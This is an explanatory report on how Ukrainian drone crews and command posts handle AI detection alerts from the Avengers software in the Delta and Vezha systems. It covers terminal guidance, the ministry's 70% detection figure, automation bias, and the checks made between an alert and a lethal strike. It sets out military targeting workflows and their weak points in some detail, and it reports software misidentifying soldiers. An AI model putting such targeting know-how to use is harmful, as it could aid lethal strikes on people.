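# How Ukrainian drone crews act on AI detection alerts, and the risk of automation bias

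## What does a detection alert look like to a Ukrainian drone crew?

Ukraine's army watches much of its front line with Russia through small drones, which produce far more video than soldiers have time to watch. Software now scans much of this video and marks possible Russian vehicles, soldiers or positions. Each mark is a detection alert, which can appear as a coloured box on a pilot's screen or a signal flashing beside one of thirty videos in a command post. A person must then decide whether to ignore it, look closer, put it on a shared map or send an attack drone.

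That decision can go wrong through automation bias, which means relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. Outsiders have little evidence of how often this happens in Ukraine. The units publish very little, and most public knowledge of their screens comes from the defence ministry, companies selling software, visiting reporters and the occasional foreign officer.

### The map, the video and the model

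Delta is the Ukrainian military's central digital battlefield map and command system. Soldiers open it in a browser or an app, on a phone or computer, and see enemy and friendly positions on a live map. Méheut and Konovalova (2026) recount its history for the New York Times in *Ukraine’s Most Potent Weapon*. A volunteer group, Aerorosvidka, began experimenting with reconnaissance drones in 2014. Its sightings reached the artillery through a chain of radio calls, and the target had often gone by then, so the volunteers built a shared map. The army largely kept to paper for years, but the system spread after Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022 and had become the military's unified system by the summer of 2025. More than 200,000 members of Ukraine's forces use it, according to NATO Allied Command Transformation's *From Civilian Science to Operational Impact* (2026).

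Vezha is the part of Delta that gathers live drone video for viewing and analysis. A battalion of the Territorial Defence Forces built the first version for its own use, and the defence ministry's innovation centre then turned it into a common platform, according to the ministry's *The battlefield video analysis platform known as Vezha is now accessible*. Drone crews, artillery and command posts can watch the same stream and talk to each other over it.

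Avengers, the computer-vision platform of the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, supplies the alerts. Its models detect enemy equipment in the video, including tanks, armoured vehicles and light vehicles, according to the ministry's *Independent assessment confirms DELTA remains compliant with all cybersecurity standards after scaling*. The models are trained on battlefield frames in which people have marked the targets. The training set now holds 5 million frames, most of them from Delta, so new video is also used to train later models.

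### One feed, from the drone to the command post

A reconnaissance crew has a pilot, who flies the drone and points the camera, and usually a navigator or observer, who helps interpret the video. Early in 2022, crews recorded footage on memory cards and sometimes carried the cards to a computer, the drone commander Heorhii Volkov recalls in *Ukraine’s AI Drones Hunt the Enemy*, an article from the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), a think tank. Now a Starlink satellite terminal sends the video live.

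In an article for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point, James Andreasen describes how an operator receives alerts. Andreasen is a US Army helicopter pilot who spent six months with the American group that assists Ukraine's forces. The operator sits at a Vezha dashboard showing thirty live feeds, which the operator has picked from a larger pool by unit and area. Some feeds come from crews that support the operator's own unit, and others come from neighbours whose cameras overlap the sector. Avengers scans the connected video in the background, and when it detects a probable vehicle, an alert flashes beside the feed.

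The operator, now acting as a video analyst, looks at the picture and classifies the object only as far as the evidence allows, perhaps as a "howitzer" or perhaps only as a "car" or "unknown". The operator then publishes the object to a Delta layer, a map overlay that everyone with permission can see. The record includes coordinates, the time, an image, the source and the handle of the person who reported it. Intelligence analysts elsewhere can later correct or refine the entry.

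In other command posts the duty officer does this job. Méheut and Konovalova watched one at work in the bunker of the First Separate Assault Regiment. On the video, a frame around a Russian soldier running along a tree line turned red. The officer logged the soldier's coordinates, a diamond appeared on every nearby unit's map, and within minutes three attack drones were in the air. The first missed. The officer then sent footage of the attack and its location to two other units, whose drone teams could try next.

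Duty officers have a lot to do besides looking at alerts. One officer in that bunker wore three headsets to coordinate units on the ground. In Michigan Public's *Inside a secret Ukrainian drone command post* (2024), another officer, call sign Pip, described watching 16 to 18 drone broadcasts at once. Alerts exist because officers have so much to follow, but they also compete for the officers' attention.

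The commander sets priorities, boundaries and restrictions, and has the authority to order a strike. Ukrainian forces delegate that authority to the lowest level able to act. In Andreasen's example, the local commander has delegated it before the alert appears, so nobody has to phone a headquarters for permission. The last person in the sequence is the pilot of the attack drone, often a small first-person-view (FPV) drone flown through its own camera. The pilot can see the target directly during the approach, and the strike crew can message the crew that made the record to ask, for example, whether the vehicle is still moving.

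The reconnaissance crew and anyone watching the stream in Vezha see the video in which the software found something, but the commander and the strike crew may first see the same object as a diamond on a map, with an image and a colleague's handle attached. Andreasen lists what a Delta record can hold, including earlier observations and current status, but does not say whether it shows a strike crew that software, rather than a person, first detected the object. If it does not, the crew could rely on a software detection while believing that a colleague had spotted the object.

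### Three things that go by the name of AI targeting

Reports from the war use "AI targeting" to describe alerts on streamed video, boxes on a pilot's screen, and the guidance of a drone in its last seconds of flight. These occur at different stages, and only the alerts and boxes are relevant to automation bias, in the sense of accepting a machine's suggestion.

A Vezha alert comes from software that analyzes many video feeds at once. A drone with no AI on board can still trigger an alert, because the analysis happens after its video reaches the network. The person who sees the alert is typically in a command post and may be watching another unit's video.

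Boxes on the pilot's screen come from software on the drone or in its control station. In footage that Andreasen reviewed, some systems drew boxes and "probable classifications" on the live display during flight. A box marks a part of the picture that may deserve a closer look. A drone with this software doesn't have to connect to Delta, and if it doesn't, people outside the crew may never know that a box appeared.

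Terminal guidance, or last-mile targeting, starts after the pilot selects an object on the screen. The software then keeps the drone on that object for the final several hundred metres of the flight, according to Litnarovych (2026), in *Ukraine Is Training AI to Hunt Russian Targets*. Drones use it because Russian jamming cuts the link between pilot and drone just when the pilot needs it. Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine* compares the basic technique to the focus tracking in a decent digital camera. Newer versions try to recognise the object itself instead of following a patch of pixels, so a shadow or a line of trees is less likely to break the lock.

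Terminal guidance can also fail, for instance by locking on to the wrong feature, but by then a human has made the choice and the software is carrying it out. Andreasen points out that a stale coordinate or a weak identification can send a drone that works as designed to the wrong place. The risk of trusting a machine's suggestion too much therefore arises earlier, when somebody accepts or rejects an alert or a box.

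One drone may combine several of these functions. It may show boxes around possible targets, let the pilot pick one, and then hold the target through the dive. A strike drone with terminal guidance may also attack something that Avengers found in another crew's video an hour earlier. When an official or manufacturer says only that "AI" took part in a strike, readers can't tell whether anyone saw a machine's suggestion.

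One mode of operation has no obvious place for an alert. *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models*, an August 2026 release from the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, describes two of the most common uses of models trained on the Avengers data. One is terminal guidance. In the other, an unmanned system enters a designated area, detects a target by itself and acts "in accordance with the mission logic". The ministry does not say there whether a person approves the attack first. In its later *Smart weapons*, it states that a human operator makes the final decision on target selection and engagement. Andreasen, writing from the American side, found that systems that search, select and attack on their own are uncommon. Drones that do all three pose a different problem, because there is no alert for anyone to trust too much.

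### What the boxes and colours mean

Colour schemes differ between systems. On the screens that Méheut and Konovalova saw, green frames marked Russian equipment, blue frames marked Ukrainian forces, orange meant that friend and foe were hard to tell apart, and red marked the running soldier.

The German newspaper Bild studied a different display, in strike videos that the Azov 1st Corps of Ukraine's National Guard published from the area around Dobropillia, near Pokrovsk. According to the summary in benborges.xyz's *Ukrainian one-way attack drones adopt AI-assisted targeting while keeping humans in control*, green boxes surround potential targets and purple boxes surround "pre-recognized" ones, a term the summary doesn't define. A box turns red once the operator approves the attack with the cursor. The software can follow several targets at once, and the operator can set which types take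 priority. A Ukrainian source involved in fielding the drones confirmed to Bild that the footage was genuine and said specialists prefer the term "advanced computer vision".

Red meant "Russian soldier" in the regiment's bunker and "a human has approved this" in the Azov videos. These are separate systems and the same people may never use both, but a soldier who moved from one to the other would have to relearn whether red comes before or after the decision to strike. Official pictures don't establish a convention either. The image on the ministry's August release shows a target in a green box under a graphic grid, with no explanation of the green.

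The colours may also indicate more than the vision software can determine. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told the Kyiv Independent that such software can tell a tank from a human, but that distinguishing a Russian from a Ukrainian soldier, or a soldier from a civilian, remained unsolved. To mark a running man as Russian, the system must then use something besides his shape, or else guess. It could use the positions of friendly units, which Delta also holds, but Méheut and Konovalova do not explain how it chose the colour. It is safer to treat the side a frame indicates as less certain than the presence of a person or vehicle. The orange frame is the only sign of doubt described in these published accounts.

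A confidence score beside the box, showing how strongly the model's output supports the label, would be a more exact sign. Andreasen mentions probable classifications but no number, and neither do the accounts of the regiment's bunker and the Azov videos. The software very likely computes one. The Kyiv Independent reports that much of Ukraine's visual AI relies on open-source programs such as YOLOv8, and such detectors score every candidate box and display only those above a cut-off. If the screen omits the score, a box that barely passed the cut-off looks the same as a box around a tank in an open field.

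### What the 70% figure measures

In its August 2026 release, the ministry said the detection system handles more than 100,000 drone video streams a month, or over 3,000 a day. It said the system detects 70% of the targets in these streams in real time. *UK considering using Ukraine's Avengers Labs data for target identification* (Rozouvan, 2026) dates the release to 10 August. In October, UNITED24 Media's *What Can Ukraine’s Battlefield AI Do?* still gave an older ministry figure of 50,000 streams a month.

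The ministry has been inconsistent about what the 70% detection rate covers. The August release applies it to all enemy targets, which would include infantry. The later *Smart weapons* gives it as 70% of the enemy equipment shown in Vezha streams, with 2.2 seconds to detect a single piece. Both figures date back to 2025, when the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Enemy equipment detected in 2 seconds* gave them for vehicles and equipment. The 70% more likely refers to equipment, since Avengers searches primarily for vehicles and military hardware. The rate has stayed at exactly 70% for more than a year despite a large increase in video, which suggests that the ministry has been repeating one measurement. None of these releases describes the test behind it.

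In September 2024, the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *12 000 enemy targets are detected by the Ukrainian military weekly* reported that Avengers was finding 12,000 vehicles and other pieces of equipment a week. Writers on the war still cite this earlier figure, but it describes the system as it was then, and it counts detections without giving the share that people later found to be correct.

The 70% is a detection rate, the share of real targets that the software flags, so out of a hundred Russian vehicles visible in the video, it flags seventy and misses thirty. From this figure alone, too, a crew can't work out how likely a particular alert is to be right. That likelihood is the positive predictive value, the share of alerts that are correct, and it also depends on how often the software flags scenes with no target in them (the false-alarm rate) and how common targets are.

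An invented example shows how much the share of correct alerts can vary at the same detection rate. Suppose the software goes through 1,000 short clips, 50 of which show a Russian vehicle. At a detection rate of 70%, it flags 35 of the 50. If it also flags 1% of the 950 empty clips, that adds about 10 false alerts, and nearly four alerts in five are correct. If it flags 10% of the empty clips, that adds 95 false alerts, and only about one alert in four is correct. The ministry could truthfully advertise 70% in either case. Developers can also raise the detection rate by lowering the cut-off for showing a box, but this produces more false alerts. False alerts can wear down the attention of the people who receive them, yet the ministry's releases on Avengers give neither a false-alarm rate nor a positive predictive value.

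### Names for the ways people get it wrong

The missing accuracy figure matters because automation bias is defined by comparing reliance with accuracy. An analyst who passes on nearly every alert shows automation bias if the model is right one time in four, but may be behaving sensibly if it is right 99 times in 100, even when the one false alert turns out to be a burnt-out wreck. An observer in the command post who only counted the alerts the analyst accepted could not tell which case this was.

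Automation bias produces two kinds of error. A commission error is acting on a machine's incorrect output. Volkov told CEPA that the software sometimes mistakes puddles with a metallic glint for vehicles. A duty officer who marks such a puddle on the map as a truck, leading a crew to use a drone on it, has made a commission error. An omission error is missing something because the machine did not flag it. For example, a howitzer might be half visible on one of eighteen feeds without triggering an alert, and the officer, who has come to wait for alerts, never looks at that feed. If the howitzer were so well hidden under netting that no one could have seen it, the software would have missed it, but the officer would not have made an omission error. By the ministry's own figure, 30% of visible equipment draws no alert, so occasions for omission errors cannot be rare.

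Algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias, is rejecting a machine's advice when it is right or more reliable than the alternative. For example, a pilot who has already followed three alerts to puddles today flies past a detection box that does contain a truck.

"Human in the loop" describes an arrangement in which a person must approve a strike before it happens. In the Azov videos, for example, the operator has to confirm the target with the cursor. That click meets the definition even if the operator has hardly looked at the picture.

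## What happens between an alert and a strike?

A person's approval of a strike is weak evidence that anyone would have noticed a mistake, so it is more useful to look for checks. A check is something a person does between the alert and the strike that could reveal that the alert is wrong. A commander's order is therefore a check only if the commander looks at some evidence before giving it.

### Four ways to catch a wrong alert

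The quickest check is a glance at the frame that the software marked. An analyst can use it to rule out errors that are plain in the picture, such as a box around a shed, but not to learn what the frame doesn't show, such as whether the crew abandoned the vehicle last week. A glance is also least reliable on the footage that developers built the software for. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, reports that the Avengers models focus on small objects in low-resolution or poor-quality video because people find those hardest to see. The analyst may therefore have to judge by eye an object they can barely make out.

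Checking an alert more closely takes the drone crew as well as the analyst. The crew can zoom in, circle, drop lower or wait to see whether the object moves. A glint on a puddle will usually change as the camera moves, while a truck keeps its shape. CSIS reports that the thermal camera on the X10D, a reconnaissance drone from the American company Skydio, lets an operator judge whether a vehicle ran recently or has stood abandoned. Good decoys can still pass these checks. Both armies put out inflatable tanks and fake artillery, which confuse people as well as software. The analyst who receives a Vezha alert may not control the camera, and then has to ask the drone's crew, perhaps in another unit, to turn back.

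A second person or source can help if it is independent of the first. A colleague who looks at the same frame may catch something the first person missed through inattention, but both will see the same misleading glint on a puddle. A different source can expose a problem with the picture itself. In the Modern War Institute's *Borrow What Works*, James Andreasen, the US Army pilot, writes that an electronic warfare team may recognise a transmitter that a video analyst cannot, or a second reconnaissance crew may find the same equipment later in a different place. The map can also show that a supposedly Russian vehicle is where a Ukrainian one should be. Lyuba Shipovich, who heads the Ukrainian technology organisation Dignitas Ukraine, told CEPA that tools like Delta have "dramatically reduced friendly fire", though the article gives no figures. The map won't help a Ukrainian unit whose position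 on it is missing or out of date. Adding more colleagues provides no check if they see only a diamond on the map.

The last check is the attack pilot's own view on approach. Only the pilot can catch a change that happened after everyone else had looked, such as a truck driving off or a soldier raising his hands. From close up, the pilot may also see that a tank is a dummy. But the view is brief and often poor. According to CSIS, many FPV drones still send analogue video, which is cheap and reliable but low in resolution, and the signal can lag by two to three seconds. The pilot also expects to see a tank, because somebody has already marked one on the map.

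The footage that crews review after a hit can confirm damage and may even show that the target was a decoy, but it can't prevent a mistaken strike because the drone has already exploded.

### Reported strikes, check by check

Méheut and Konovalova's New York Times article of 26 August 2026 gives the fullest public account of what follows an alert. In a scene from the bunker of the First Separate Assault Regiment, a frame turned red around a running soldier, and three attack drones took off within minutes.

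The duty officer almost certainly looked at the video, if only for long enough to log the soldier's position. The reporters don't mention anyone zooming in, asking the reconnaissance crew for another pass, or comparing the man's position with those of Ukrainian soldiers nearby. Other troops in the bunker were watching the screens and could have spoken up. Every unit in the area could see the diamond on the map and might have objected too, but a unit would have needed to open the record or the video to have any evidence to judge.

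The two drone teams that received video of the first drone's miss could study it before they attacked, so it could serve as a check in a way that film of a hit could not. Méheut and Konovalova do not say whether the teams studied it, what any of the pilots saw, or what happened to the soldier.

In this scene, then, someone almost certainly glanced at the detection, and there were several opportunities to check it more carefully. Someone may have looked again without the article mentioning it. The reporters describe the view from the bunker, not from the pilots' screens, and a writer telling a story about speed can easily leave out a pause to zoom in. An orange frame, which in the bunker marks doubt about whether a target is friend or foe, would be a natural prompt for a closer look, but the article doesn't describe what an officer does on seeing one.

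Another officer showed the reporters a different kind of check by clicking on a diamond that marked a Russian howitzer. A tab opened with the time of the first sighting, the number of attacks and the units that had made them. A crew that reads this history can avoid wasting a drone on a gun already wrecked. The history is less helpful if the original sighting was wrong, since it may then list attacks on a decoy.

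In a scene the journalist David Kirichenko described for CEPA, a drone takes a closer look before a strike. The reconnaissance drone, from the Khartiia Brigade's Yasni Ochi ("Clear Eyes") unit, detects movement at a tree line and zooms in, and an enemy vehicle appears on the operator's screen. Kirichenko doesn't say whether a person or software worked the zoom. Heorhii Volkov, the unit's commander, then orders a strike. The decision therefore involves a second person, but Volkov may have studied the video or simply taken the operator's word.

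The attack drone took off about 20 km from the target. At an assumed speed of 100 km/h, it would take 12 minutes to get there, long enough for a vehicle to leave, so the pilot's view on approach was important. But the link was "spotty". A red marker bounced on the screen, the lock held, and the drone dived. Volkov says elsewhere in the article that operators have to double-check automatic locks because trees and puddles can confuse the software. Somebody may have done so here, but the scene doesn't show it. Other drones then flew over to confirm the hit, when a mistake could no longer be corrected.

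Illia Malko, a drone intelligence operator in Khartiia, described the step before the strike, telling CEPA that live streams let operators add targets to the Delta map "almost immediately". Malko wasn't talking about alerts in particular, but the phrase suggests that operators often add a target after only a glance.

An older report, carried by Michigan Public in December 2024, describes a strike without any software alert. It comes from a command post near Pokrovsk that directs drones for the 68th Separate Jaeger Brigade. Drones carrying bombs hovered in the dark and searched the snow with infrared cameras. One pilot sent back live video in which a Russian soldier was clearly visible. The soldier kept creeping towards the Ukrainian lines as the drone closed in. The duty officer was also watching when the bomb fell.

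The pilot in that scene used one drone to find the man, look more closely and attack. The man's direction of movement also helped to show which side he was on. An alert can split this work among an analyst who accepts it, an officer who maps it and a pilot who flies to the coordinates. Each may assume that someone else has looked at the target properly.

| Scene | Glance at the frame | Closer look | Second person or source | Pilot's view on approach |
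|---|---|---|---|---|
| First Separate Assault Regiment (Méheut and Konovalova) | Almost certain | No mention | Others watched the screens; no mention of a second opinion | Possible; no mention of what pilots saw |
| Khartiia Brigade strike (CEPA) | Very likely | Yes, a zoom | Commander gave the order; unclear what he saw | Unclear; poor link |
| 68th Jaeger Brigade, no software alert (Michigan Public) | Does not apply | Yes | Duty officer watched the live video | Yes |

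Three scenes are too few to show what is normal, and all come from units that chose to give a journalist access.

### When the pilot's view disappears

With terminal guidance, the pilot's last useful look at the target comes earlier, just before the lock. CSIS describes the steps for VGI-9, which drone manufacturers called one of the most widely used targeting systems. The pilot flies to the area and searches it on live video, using an enlarged picture in a corner of the screen to help identify the target. After confirming the target by eye, the pilot switches on the lock, and the drone flies the rest of the way by itself. The pilot can still adjust its aim while the link holds, for instance towards the thinnest armour on a tank, but the drone continues to the target even if the link fails.

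The pilot does look at the target, but from further away as the technology improves. CSIS reports that the range at which such software recognises targets has grown from 300 metres to an average of 1 km in combat, and to 2 km in the best conditions. Through the same lens, an object 1 km away looks less than a third as wide as at 300 metres. The situation also has more time to change after the pilot looks, because at the same assumed speed of 100 km/h, a drone needs 11 seconds to cover 300 metres and 36 seconds to cover a kilometre. A soldier can drop his rifle and raise his hands in 36 seconds, but software that only tracks him will keep following him.

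Another kit in the CSIS study, ZIR, detects targets automatically and locks on to them from 1 km away. CSIS does not describe a step where the pilot confirms ZIR's choice, although it found that, in general, people still made the decisions to engage. If there is such a step, the pilot may accept a wrong lock for the same reasons that an analyst accepts a wrong alert, since both are responding to a machine's suggestion.

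A drone without terminal guidance becomes almost impossible to steer once it loses its video link, so jamming protects mistaken targets as well as intended ones. With terminal guidance, losing the link after lock-on no longer stops the strike. If the video still arrives but the pilot's commands don't get through, the pilot may see a mistake and be unable to correct it.

Some pilots avoid the problem by flying the last stretch by hand. Andreasen found that experienced Ukrainian pilots frequently do this because they destroy more targets that way than with the tracking software. They can also notice when the software has locked on to the wrong feature. Although they fly by hand for accuracy rather than caution, doing so keeps a person in control for longer.

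Less experienced pilots have more reason to hand control to terminal guidance. CSIS reports that autonomous navigation raises the success rate of strikes from about 10–20% to 70–80%, and that soldiers can learn to use such features in half an hour to a day. The crews that gain most from terminal guidance therefore probably have the least practice at spotting a bad lock.

### A human makes the final decision

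Ukraine's Ministry of Defence gave its official position in *What is the kill chain*, published in August 2026. A kill chain is the sequence of steps in attacking a target, and the ministry lists six: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. According to the ministry, AI helps detect targets and assess them faster, but a human still makes the final decision to engage. The ministry adds that the potential consequences of an error limit how much autonomy a system gets.

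The same text contains a widely repeated claim that AI can save analysts up to 90% of the time they spend searching images and video for signs of the enemy. RBC-Ukraine's *Штучний інтелект шукає цілі для ударів по ворогу*, published on 28 August, and Censor.NET's *AI saves Defense Forces analysts up to 90% of their time* both presented this as a saving that analysts already enjoy. The ministry's English text says only that AI "can" save that much, and doesn't explain how anyone measured it. A 90% saving would cut ten hours of searching to one, but it is unclear whether that hour includes the time needed to examine the alerts. If it doesn't, the real saving is smaller. Otherwise, it matters how many alerts the analyst must examine in that hour, which the ministry doesn't state.

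The ministry's list mentions confirmation only in the "fix" stage, which consists of determining an object's exact coordinates and "confirming its status". The ministry does not define "status", or say who confirms it and from what evidence. It does say that automated recognition accelerates the "find" and "fix" stages, so it wants AI to shorten the stage that includes confirmation.

Danylo Tsvyok, who heads A1, the ministry's centre for defence AI, describes the human role in much the same way. In LB.ua's *The question is not how to achieve 100% autonomy* (2026), he says that AI makes recommendations and a human, informed by them, makes the final decision. He allows exceptions, such as an automatic gun turret that could work by itself if the enemy is advancing from a known direction and the users are "absolutely certain" that no friendly forces are in the area. Where civilians may be present,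 he says, the difficulty is managing the risk.

The armed forces' communications department went further in its reply to an information request, according to dev.ua's *The Armed Forces of Ukraine explained where AI is already being used*. It said that AI was not integrated into command decisions at all, because integration would require thorough checks, testing and training, and the consequences of errors could be too serious. It also said that only the responsible military personnel make decisions based on AI analysis. This is compatible with the bunker scene if the department counts a red frame as analysis and the launch of three drones as the decision.

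All these statements cover who decides, but very little about what that person must have seen. A duty officer who accepts a red frame at a glance satisfies the rule just as a pilot who circles twice before locking on does. The ministry says the principle is more than a declaration because Brave1, the state's defence technology cluster, gives grants only to developers who comply with its requirements for ethical AI. Those conditions may affect what a company builds, but they don't set how carefully a crew must check an alert.

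### What the written rules require

There appears to be no public order, manual or training text that tells crews how to confirm a software alert. Units may well have such rules and would have good reason to keep them secret, because a Russian unit that knew what Ukrainian crews look for could build its decoys to match.

The most relevant published order is much more general. It is Order 164, the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Інструкція про порядок виконання норм міжнародного гуманітарного права у Збройних Силах України* (2017), which instructs the armed forces on international humanitarian law. Under it, a person counts as a civilian if there is doubt about their status, and a civilian object still counts as civilian if there is doubt about whether the enemy is using it for military purposes. The instruction forbids attacks that are not directed at a specific military target. It also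 forbids killing people who are clearly surrendering, or who are too badly wounded to defend themselves and are not resisting.

These rules apply however a soldier notices a target, including through an alert. A detection box around a person doesn't remove doubt about who they are, so somebody has to resolve it before a strike. A glance at one frame will rarely reveal a wound or an attempt to surrender, so the crew would have to spot these during the closer look or through the pilot's view on approach.

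The instruction also refers to Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military one. The instruction defines feasible precautions as those practicable in the circumstances of the moment, including military considerations. This definition seems to require more checking from a crew whose drone can safely hover for another minute than from one about to lose its target, but it doesn't set how many times a crew must look.

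*Application of the norms of international humanitarian law during armed conflict* (2026), from the Kyiv Institute of the National Guard of Ukraine, lists outdated provisions in Order 164 among the main problems, along with ineffective training, poor integration of the law into tactical planning and a lack of regulatory control over new technologies. The study also found that people rated their own knowledge of the law highly but had little motivation to study it.

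Even the basic vocabulary is unsettled. CSIS found that Ukraine had no formal definition of "autonomy" or "autonomous weapons system" in law or policy, and that Ukrainian sources often used "autonomous" to mean "unmanned". Some documents below that level do contain definitions. *The Use of Unmanned Systems in Armed Conflicts* (2026), guidelines from the humanitarian organisation Geneva Call that draw on Order 164, quotes a Ukrainian military doctrine of January 2024. The doctrine defines an unmanned system as equipment that can perform tasks "autonomously, remotely, or in accordance with a pre-set plan of actions". The guidelines also define autonomous unmanned systems separately, as a type of unmanned system.

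The doctrine's definition covers both a drone that a pilot steers all the way and one that flies its last kilometre alone. A pilot who steers all the way can put off the final decision until just before impact, but if the drone finishes alone, the pilot may have to decide at lock-on, half a minute earlier and from a much smaller image of the target.

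## Do Ukrainian operators trust the tools?

Ukraine's published rules leave crews to judge how hard to check a detection, so their trust in the software matters a lot. Pilots, commanders and officers who have talked to reporters since late 2024 mostly like terminal guidance, disagree about software that finds targets, and don't want software to attack without a person. They talk largely about software on drones. None of them describes working with the alerts that an analyst or duty officer receives in Vezha, so any lesson for the command post is an inference.

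### Keeping a drone on its target

The strongest praise comes from a pilot in the 58th Separate Rifle Brigade with the call sign Mex. In Reuters' *Ukrainian drone pilots look to AI for battlefield edge* (2025), he recalls a strike from 20 km away on what appeared to be a Russian tank and says, "Without the additional guidance, we simply could not hit it." Mex is praising the software for guiding the drone to its target, which it would have done just as well if the tank was a dummy.

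Mex also told the reporters, Pavlov and Hunder, that the system was trained on cars, motorcycles and other objects. He said that if he sets an aiming point while the drone is still 2 or 3 km from a car, the system adjusts to the car. A pilot who trusts this guidance is also trusting it to pick the right object. If two vehicles are parked close together, the pilot may not be able to see from that distance which one it has picked.

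"Michael", who commands the Typhoon drone unit of Ukraine's National Guard, was less impressed. He told Forbes around the start of 2025 that his unit had tested lock-on "a couple of times" with "quite inconclusive" results, according to the news site Euromaidan Press in *Forbes: Ukrainian AI drones claim 80% hit rate*. The software could lock on only when the target stood out clearly from its background, and summer conditions made this especially difficult. Michael still thought it could be useful against cars, motorcycles and small groups of infantry on roads.

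He also disputed the developers' claim that their drones outperform people by hitting 80% of targets, saying that a skilled pilot with good, properly configured equipment could do as well. Kirichenko (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence's Growing Role in Modern Warfare*, likewise puts the accuracy of AI-assisted FPV drones at around 80%, up from 30–50% without AI. CSIS gives a similar success rate of 70–80% for autonomous navigation, but up from only 10–20%. The sources therefore differ mainly on how well pilots do without the software. It would help a pilot who hits 15% of targets far more than one who already hits 80%, so pilots could reasonably disagree about its value.

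They may also define success differently. CSIS notes that these strikes are not very precise, and that Ukrainian forces expect a hit within a "reasonable radius" rather than on a specific point. An expert pilot, by contrast, may be aiming for the thin armour at the back of a tank's turret.

None of these percentages measures how often the target was what the crew thought it was. A crew that has watched the software hit eight targets out of ten has good reason to trust its target lock, but has learned almost nothing about whether it can tell a truck from a puddle.

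### Finding a target

The strongest praise for target recognition appears in Radio Svoboda's October 2026 article *Знайшов – уразив. Уже без оператора* (roughly, "Found it, hit it, with no operator"). Its summary quotes an unnamed speaker, presumably a drone operator, who calls the software "super". The speaker says you may not even see the target, but the AI sees it from a kilometre away and is already aiming at it with a little square.

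Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* quotes an officer in Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces, the military branch for drones, who spoke anonymously in 2026. He said that AI-assisted drones in battlefield tests regularly missed targets that sharp-eyed pilots could spot. Developers had plenty of footage of Russian tanks in fields to train on, but he said the AI "still misses quite a lot of stuff that people are able to see". He thought it would improve with time.

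The two speakers may have used different systems, but both could be right even if they used the same one. Suppose an area contains 100 vehicles, and a pilot and the software each find 70, but only 50 of these are the same vehicles. Each finds 20 that the other misses, so together they find 90. The speaker in Radio Svoboda is impressed by the 20 that only the software finds, and the officer is complaining about the 20 that it misses but the pilot finds.

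A pilot will find the software's extra 20 hard to check, especially at a distance. "Jack", who programs AI drones for the National Guard, told Euromaidan Press that reliability drops quickly when a target is only a few pixels across. By a rough calculation, a camera with a 90-degree field of view takes in a scene about 2 km wide at a distance of 1 km, so a 6 m truck takes up about four pixels of a picture 1,280 pixels across. With a 30-degree lens, it would take up about 14 pixels. So when an operator can't make out the target, the software is often near its limit too. Software on the drone may have one advantage, because it can use the camera's picture before a poor radio link degrades it.

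A confidence score could warn the operator about these faint targets. Merlin Hipp, founder of the German company Lancelot Systems, which works with Ukraine, showed Euromaidan Press a display with a percentage above each Russian vehicle. The percentages were lower for vehicles in the background and rose to 90% for some in the foreground. Hipp said the model identifies targets with "over 80% certainty". That figure is the model's own estimate, not a measured accuracy, and is unrelated to the 80% hit rate that other developers advertise. To test whether the score is reliable, someone would have to collect many objects that the model marked at 80% and check whether it identified about four in five correctly. Even without that test, a low score could prompt a pilot to look again.

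### Attacking without a person

Distrust is most widespread toward software that attacks by itself. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS, a former adviser to the Ukrainian government, said in a March 2025 interview with the news site GZERO, *In Ukraine’s AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots*, that every branch of the military she had spoken to said it did not trust the technology yet. Developers could already combine a target-recognition chip and an autonomous-flight chip in one drone, which could then find and attack a target. But the military did not allow this, Bondar said, because mistakes and false positives were still far too common.

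Bondar also described cases in which software classified a Ukrainian soldier as Russian. Nobody died, but the people who saw the mistake concluded that they couldn't leave such decisions to a machine. For them, keeping a human in the loop was more a safety measure than an ethical principle. Bondar's account is second-hand and she gives no error rate, but her contacts across the military make her evidence broader than any one pilot's. She knows only about mistakes that somebody noticed, and people might have recorded others as ordinary friendly-fire deaths or successful strikes.

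Sources told Euromaidan Press in 2026 that many Ukrainians, and even Russians, were wary of autonomous weapons, especially if false positives could lead to friendly fire. Soldiers therefore have a selfish reason as well as a moral one to check an alert, since the person detected could be a comrade from a nearby trench.

Kirichenko's article paraphrases two pilots with stricter views. Danylo, call sign "Kasper", of the 108th Territorial Defence Brigade, thinks AI can help with targeting, but only after a human has identified the threat. Terminal guidance fits this condition, but an alert may not, because the software finds the object before any person does. Kasper might accept that an analyst who confirms an alert has identified the threat, or he might insist that a person see the object first. Vasyl, call sign "Whiskas", of the 128th Mountain Assault Brigade, argues that people shouldn't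 trust algorithms with human lives. If he means this as a moral principle, a lower error rate won't change his mind.

In September 2026, Robert Brovdi, who commands the Unmanned Systems Forces, said humanity was gradually losing control of AI in warfare and called autonomous drones a "plague of the third millennium", according to 24 Kanal's *Автономність без контролю* (2026). His remarks suggest that he thinks the drones work, but they are little evidence of whether his pilots trust the detection boxes on their screens. President Volodymyr Zelenskyy has also warned that AI could lead battlefield decisions as soon as 2027, according to Kakissis's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026).

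A pilot can oppose autonomous weapons, believe firmly that a human must make the decision, and still show automation bias by approving every box the software draws.

### Trust that matches the conditions

A pilot's trust in an AI tool should depend on how accurate the tool is in the conditions at hand. Researchers who study how people work with machines call this calibrated trust. If a lock-on system nearly always holds a motorcycle on an open road but often loses a soldier in a wood, a pilot with calibrated trust will rely on it on the road, where constant checking would waste effort, and watch it closely in the wood.

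Heorhii Volkov, the Khartiia Brigade drone commander, comes closest to this in public. He has warned about trees and puddles, but he also told CEPA that his unit gets much of its edge from a drone with AI targeting. Michael's verdict is also mixed, favorable on open roads and unfavorable in poor contrast. Both men know roughly where the tool fails, but neither can say how often, and a pilot would need at least a rough idea of the rate to decide how carefully to check a lock.

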